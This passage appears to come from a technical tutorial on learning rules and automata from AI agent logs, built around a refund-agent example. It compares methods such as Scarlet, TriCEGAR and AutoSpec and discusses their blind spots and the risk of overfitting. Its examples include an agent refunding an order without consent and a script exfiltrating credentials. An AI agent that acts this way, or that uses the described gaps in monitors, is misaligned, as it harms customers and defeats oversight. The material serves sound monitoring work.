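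Symbols that never occur add more uninformative rules. If the engineer adds COUNTER from the codebook, although no customer in this log asked for different terms, there are 42 new candidates, and 28 of them hold. In 21 of these, COUNTER is the trigger, so they hold vacuously with support 0, and any minimum support above 0 removes them. The other seven have the form "no COUNTER after a". "No COUNTER after REQUEST" has support 4 and confidence 1, the same as the consent rule, only because nobody made a counter-offer. A miner should therefore report a prohibition only if both symbols occur often enough that the forbidden order would probably have appeared by chance.

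### Formula learners

A formula learner has no fixed templates. It searches for a short formula that holds in every run of one group and in no run of another, so someone first has to sort the runs into good and bad. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, describe such a learner, called Scarlet. In their example, a robot should collect rubbish from an office and then empty it into a container. In the good run it visits the office first, and in a bad run it visits the container first. A formula that separates them is

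F(office ∧ XF container).

Two more bad runs visit the places in the right order but cross a wet area, so the formula needs a second part, G ¬wet. Scarlet enumerates short formulas that fix an order of events, then joins them with "and" and "or" until they separate the two groups. It can return a usable formula even if it runs out of time, but not necessarily the shortest one. Its formulas also leave out the until operator, so they can't express the precedence template directly.

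The size of the alphabet limits how far such a search can get. Raha and colleagues give a formula for the number of candidates, which grows about sevenfold with each operator or symbol added to a candidate. That rate fits an alphabet of one symbol. For larger alphabets, the same counting method gives a factor of about 3 + 4√|Σ|, where |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. The factor is about 14 for seven symbols and 21 for 20.

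A short formula can separate good runs from bad ones for the wrong reason. Suppose a person marks run 4 of the refund log as bad and the other three as good. One of the shortest formulas that separate them is XX ASK, which means "the third event is ASK". It holds in runs 1 to 3, where the agent looked up one order before asking, and fails in run 4, where the agent looked up two. Used as a rule, the formula would forbid an agent to look up two orders but allow it to refund an order without asking.

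*Mining Beyond the Bools* shows how further runs can correct such a rule. In a small game, a player must cross a frozen lake without stepping into any of three holes. From two successful and two failed runs, the miner learned that the player must reach the goal and must never move up. A controller that followed this rule walked straight down into a hole. With that failure added to the log, the miner replaced the rule with "avoid holes 0 and 1", and after a fall into hole 2, it found the correct rule. A shop can't let its agent pay wrong refunds to improve a rule, but it can collect similar failures with simulated customers.

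The same experiments show how much the predicates matter. When the miner could compare the player's position with the position of each hole, 12 successful and 12 failed runs on one board were enough to win on all 50 test boards with new layouts. When it received the coordinates as separate binary digits, it found formulas such as "the second binary digit of x is eventually 1", which separated the training runs but described nothing about the game. Likewise, for the refund agent, the predicate "this refund is for the order named in the question" is more useful than any property of the order number alone.

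Scarlet can also tolerate noise by accepting a formula that misclassifies up to a chosen share of runs. If bad runs are rare, this lets trivial formulas through. For example, if 3 per cent of runs are bad, a formula that is always true misclassifies only those runs, so Scarlet accepts it at a tolerance of 3 per cent or more. An engineer who sets the tolerance from the label error rate should therefore measure errors separately for good and bad runs.

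### Automata learners

An automata learner usually starts with a tree that contains every observed run. The four refund runs share their openings and give a tree of 13 states. The tree accepts only those runs, so the learner merges states to generalize. Cho and colleagues cite Gold's 1967 result that no method can reliably identify the true automaton from examples of actual behaviour alone. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about which states are equivalent. The table shows how much the results differ on the runs of SWE-agent, the program that repairs software.

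| Method | States it merges | States on SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | those reached by the same symbol | 25 |
| Alergia | those with statistically similar continuations | 35 |
| k-Tails, one step | those with the same possible next symbols | 75 |
| k-Tails, two steps | those with the same possible next two symbols | 333 |
| RPNI, no bad runs supplied | hardly any (stopped after 120 seconds) | 59,510 |
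| EDSM, no bad runs supplied | all | 1 |

Merging by the last symbol reduces the refund tree from 13 states to 8. It also adds behaviour that no run contained, because two refunds in a row in run 4 become a loop that allows any number of refunds after one YES. Cho and colleagues then drop any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way to continue from its state. In the refund log, this removes the step from ASK to NO, so the automaton no longer allows a customer to refuse.

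Such an automaton keeps only the last symbol, so it loses the consent rule when a second look-up comes between the answer and the refund. k-Tails can preserve the rule if it compares states over enough future steps. With the second look-up, the states after YES and NO have the same next symbol, so the comparison must cover two steps to reach the refund or replacement that distinguishes them. Each additional event in between requires another step, and the number of states grows quickly. The precedence template avoids this problem because it only tracks whether a YES has occurred, however long ago.

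An engineer who wants the small automaton can put the memory into the symbols, for example by splitting LOOKUP into look-ups before and after consent. But the engineer has to know beforehand that consent matters, and prediction tests won't reveal this. On SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next symbol is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 with one previous symbol, 0.80 with two and 0.79 with three. Remembering more than two symbols barely improves the average prediction, even though a particular rule may depend on it.

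### Three rounds on the refund log

A template miner suits the consent rule best because the rule's events can be any distance apart and mining it needs no bad runs. With tool names as symbols, the only rule the miner finds that connects refunds to customers is the trivial "no issue_refund until user_message". To read a rule back, the engineer lists the concrete event behind each trigger and witness. Here, the opening request is a witness in every run. The rule still holds if the engineer deletes "yes please" from a copy of run 1, which confirms that it is trivial.

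In the next round, the engineer splits `user_message` into REQUEST, YES and NO. The miner now finds the consent rule, "no REFUND until YES". Run 1 would violate this rule if "yes please" were deleted, so the rule isn't trivial. Although the rule has a confidence of 1, the events still give the engineer a reason to do further work.

| Refund | Consent before it | Question that the customer answered |
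|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | "yes please" | "refund $40?" |
| Order 31 | "go ahead" | "refund $40?" |
| Order 40 | "yes" | asks about order 40 |
| Order 41 | the same "yes" | asks about order 40 |

The last two rows have the same witness, although the question was about only one of the orders. The rule has no exceptions, so the problem shows up only among the successes. The best ones to read first are those that share a witness.

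In the third round, the engineer attaches order numbers to REFUND and YES. This makes the rule more useful, although its confidence falls to 0.75 because the refund of order 41 is now an exception.

### A fault or a wrong rule

The log doesn't show whether the exception is a fault. Run 4 is a fault if the shop requires separate consent for each order, but no event records that requirement. The customer may have asked for both refunds in the opening message, in which case the agent had consent and reducing the message to the symbol REQUEST lost that detail. Or the shop may refund certain orders without asking, for instance after a product recall. The X11 programs that broke the manual's timestamp rule posed the same problem, since some had bugs, while others were correct and the rule was too broad.

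The count is no help either. A confidence of 0.75 is what a sound rule with one violation would produce, and also what a wrong rule with one legitimate exception would produce. A person who knows the shop's policy has to read the whole run and decide. If it is a fault, the rule stands and the agent needs correcting. If the opening message contained consent, the codebook needs to change so that a request can also count as YES. If the policy has an exception, the rule needs another witness:

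¬REFUND_x W (YES_x ∨ RECALL_x).

These decisions also show whether the alphabet is fine enough. Suppose the shop judges run 4 to be a fault. In a later run 5, the agent looks up two orders, asks about both, gets a "yes" and refunds both, which is correct. Without order numbers, runs 4 and 5 produce the same sequence:

REQUEST, LOOKUP, LOOKUP, ASK, YES, REFUND, REFUND.

If two runs have identical symbol sequences, no rule over those symbols can allow one run and forbid the other, whichever miner the engineer uses. If people judge those runs differently, the symbols have to change. When the sequences differ, some rule over the existing symbols can separate the runs, although it may be as unhelpful as "the third event is ASK".

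### Splitting symbols that lead to different behaviour

Waiting for people to find such pairs is slow, but an algorithm can find them in active automata learning, where the learner can run the system on inputs of its choice. *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) describes an algorithm that starts with a coarse alphabet in which many concrete inputs share a symbol. If the learned automaton makes a wrong prediction, the algorithm checks whether two inputs with the same symbol led to different behaviour, and splits the symbol if they did.

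*Automata Learning through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to data values. Its method first ignores most of the values in a message. When the same sequence of symbols then produces different responses, the method refines the abstraction by testing whether a value equals an earlier one. The paper uses it to learn models of the biometric passport and of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls. The third round on the refund log similarly refined "a refund" to "a refund of the order that the customer agreed to".

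An engineer can't run such experiments on finished logs, but could try them with a simulated customer. If YES and NO share the symbol REPLY, the engineer replays two copies of run 1 up to the question, answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and compares what the agent does. A language-model agent can act differently on identical inputs, so the engineer has to test each answer many times.

This approach has a serious weakness for finding violations, because it discovers the distinctions an agent makes rather than those it should make. An agent that pays refunds whatever the customer answers would react to "yes" and "no" in the same way. The algorithm would leave both answers merged in one symbol, and the alphabet could not express the rule that this agent breaks.

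### Splits by information gain

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives its abstraction from logs, without experiments. It keeps tool names as the symbols for actions and learns symbols for situations. Before each tool call, the system records selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. A decision tree sorts these snapshots with yes-or-no predicates, and each leaf becomes one abstract state.

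The tree chooses the predicate that best predicts the agent's next action. Let B be the snapshots in one leaf. Their entropy is

H(B) = −Σ p_a log₂ p_a,

where p_a is the share of snapshots followed by action a. It is 0 if the next action is always the same. A predicate divides B into B₁, where it is true, and B₀, where it is false. Its information gain is

H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀).

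Five snapshots in the refund log come just before the agent paid a refund or sent a replacement. Four precede a refund and one precedes a replacement, so the entropy of the next action is 0.72 bits.

| Predicate | Next actions if true | Next actions if false | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer accepted a refund | 4 refunds | 1 replacement | 0.72 |
| The agent had looked up two orders | 2 refunds | 2 refunds, 1 replacement | 0.17 |
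| The agent's question named this order | 3 refunds, 1 replacement | 1 refund | 0.07 |

The first predicate removes all the uncertainty, so the tree splits on it and recovers the difference between YES and NO. It then stops splitting because all four snapshots in the accepting leaf precede a refund. The predicate that would expose order 41 adds no gain because the agent refunded that order too. As in the experiments on simulated customers, the method misses a distinction that the agent ignored.

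The current version of TriCEGAR couldn't make the first split from the text either. Its predicates compare numbers with a threshold, test true-or-false flags, or check the size of a collection. The design includes predicates over text vectors, but Koohestani and colleagues had not yet implemented them. A developer would have to provide "the customer accepted a refund" as a flag. Without that flag, the best split in the table is on the number of orders looked up.

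The probabilistic refinement loop that gives TriCEGAR its name is also left for future work. The system builds a probabilistic model from the abstract states and uses a model checker to compute the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. If the model checker's counterexample contains a step that no logged run supports, the loop would split the state responsible and repeat the check. The prototype learns the first tree, builds the model, computes the probabilities and flags unlikely runs.

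The researchers tested it on an agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 test runs with injected anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reads and writes, but the balance check also raised many false alarms. They suspect that some abstract states cover too many different situations. They propose refinement as the remedy, but that step doesn't exist yet.

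### Merging symbols by outcome

Where runs have outcome labels, an algorithm can instead look for symbols that it can safely merge. Cho and colleagues group their symbols into a small number of classes, and then group the classes into still broader phases. Let A be the original symbol, C its class and Y the outcome of the run. The method minimizes

I(C; A) − β · I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favours few, broad classes. The second favours classes that still predict success or failure, and β sets its weight.

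On eight datasets, this raised the average AUROC for predicting failure from 0.679 to 0.722, a gain of 0.044 before rounding. The gain was 0.143 on ATBench, the safety dataset, and practically zero on SWE-agent and OSWorld. Cho and colleagues write that six datasets had gains of at least 0.030, but their results table contains five. They also report the best number of classes and the best β for each dataset. If they chose these settings on the test data, the results overstate the method's performance.

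Merging symbols can't create information about the outcome, as the researchers prove. The score probably improved because a simple classifier learns more easily from a few broad classes than from counts of many separate symbols. The starting score of 0.679 was also low because the comparison used only symbol counts. With more detailed features, the same automata had reached 0.941 on the telecom data.

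Merging symbols based on outcomes is risky when mining rules. Suppose the shop counts a run as successful if the customer is satisfied. Customers who agree to a refund and get one are satisfied, and so are customers who refuse one and get a replacement. YES and NO then predict the outcome equally well, so the method may merge them. Run 4 might also count as successful, since its customer received two refunds.

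### Revising rules over fixed predicates

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with safety rules written by experts and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each rule combines several predicates, such as "this command deletes files" or "the robot is near a danger zone", from a fixed library of 16 to 24 per domain. A run counts as unsafe if any rule applies to any of its events.

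In each round, AutoSpec gives the current rules' missed unsafe runs and false alarms to an inductive logic programming solver, which searches for the simplest logical condition that covers one set of examples and excludes another. AutoSpec then uses the predicates the solver identifies as useful to try four kinds of edit: adding a condition, adding an exception, adding an alternative rule, or dropping a condition. It keeps the best edit if it improves the rules' performance on the labelled runs.

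In one example, the starting rule flags every network call. This includes nine safe scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The revised rule still misses a script that sends stolen credentials through another program, so AutoSpec adds an alternative condition that flags any script that both reads credentials and contacts an external host.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 191 runs of code-executing agents, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 runs of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe.

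| Test | Code execution, F1 | Household robots, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules before revision | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Revised rules, main comparison | 0.980 | 0.933 |
| Revised rules, learned on 70% of runs and tested on 30% | 0.957 | 0.842 |

The last row is the most reliable guide to performance on new runs. Ma and colleagues describe the test runs in the main comparison as separate from those used for revision. But a recall of 0.942 with three missed runs implies that the test included all 52 unsafe robot runs in the dataset, leaving none for a separate revision set. The code-execution data may also be easier than real logs, because a language model generated the safe runs and was told to avoid triggering the security predicates.

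Choosing the predicates with simple coverage statistics instead of the solver lowered F1 from 0.980 to 0.203 on the code-execution runs used for learning.

AutoSpec's rules apply to single events, so they can't express "no REFUND until YES" unless a predicate such as "the customer has accepted a refund of this order" already summarizes the history. The paper is unclear about this single-event limit, because its formal description requires all predicates in a condition to hold on the same event, but in the credentials example they hold at different steps.

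The system also can't invent a predicate. If run 4 and the correct run 5 match on every predicate in the library, no edit can classify both correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest using the mistakes that remain after the last round to decide where the library needs a new predicate. This is a practical way to find missing symbols because a person has to inspect only a few specific runs. It also avoids the weakness of TriCEGAR's criterion, since the labels record what the agent should have done.

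### Overfitting the alphabet

Any method that revises symbols after looking at the rules can go too far. An engineer who expects the consent rule to hold may see a confidence of 0.75 and look for something wrong with the symbols. Two reasonable-sounding changes would each raise the confidence to 1 without changing anything the agent did: attaching every order the agent looked up to the customer's "yes", or adding a new symbol, GOODWILL_REFUND, for refunds the agent issued without asking.

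Many such repairs can arise by chance. Suppose a rule has a small number e of exceptions, and the engineer tries to split its trigger into two symbols, one of which has no exceptions. A meaningless predicate that is true half the time puts all e exceptions on the same side with probability 2¹⁻ᵉ. The table compares trying one predicate with trying 24, the size of AutoSpec's larger libraries, assuming that the predicates are independent.

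| Exceptions to the rule | One predicate succeeds | At least one of 24 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 6% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% |

When a rule has five exceptions or fewer, the engineer will probably find a way to split the symbol that seems to explain them. Held-out runs, which play no part in choosing symbols or rules, catch most splits that fit only by chance. If the agent still breaks the rule in 10 per cent of cases after the split, the chance that 50 new occurrences of the supposedly exception-free trigger contain no exception is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

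The engineer should hold out whole runs, and preferably whole customers, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. The codebook, prompt and labeler have to be final before anyone looks at the results. If the engineer changes a symbol because of exceptions in the held-out runs, those runs have become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

Held-out runs should also vary relevant conditions that stayed constant in the training runs. In another game from *Mining Beyond the Bools*, a player has to walk around a cliff. The cliff was always one row high in the training runs, so "in the goal's row" and "on the cliff" described the same places, and the miner used the goal's row in its rule. On boards with higher cliffs, the resulting controller won only 17 of 50 games. Held-out runs with the same low cliff would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, if a shop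 mines logs from a month in which every customer had a single order, the miner could not distinguish a rule about the same order number from one about the same customer.

A held-out test can't detect a rule that has become too weak. New runs would all satisfy "No issue_refund until user_message". They would also satisfy the consent rule after the engineer has attached every looked-up order to each YES, as long as the agent looks up orders before refunding them. To catch weak rules, the engineer can keep a small set of known violations, including run 4 once someone has confirmed the fault, and copies of correct runs with the customer's consent removed. All of these should still violate the rule after every change to the symbols.

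The score on the training runs is a poor signal for when to stop. On the robot data, AutoSpec's F1 on the runs it was learning from was still rising, from 0.885 to 0.933, when it reached its limit of five rounds. Koohestani and colleagues suggest limiting the tree's depth and number of leaves, requiring a minimum information gain for each split, and validating on held-out traces.

For a log that people review, it makes sense to stop splitting symbols when no two runs with different verdicts share a symbol sequence and someone has explained every remaining exception. After that, a further split is justified only if the policy makes the distinction and both new symbols remain common enough to test. If a rule holds on all n occurrences of its trigger, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, which means about 60 occurrences are needed to bring that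 limit down to 5 per cent. With four refunds, the exact limit is 53 per cent, so splitting them further, for example by amount, would produce rules that the running log can't support.
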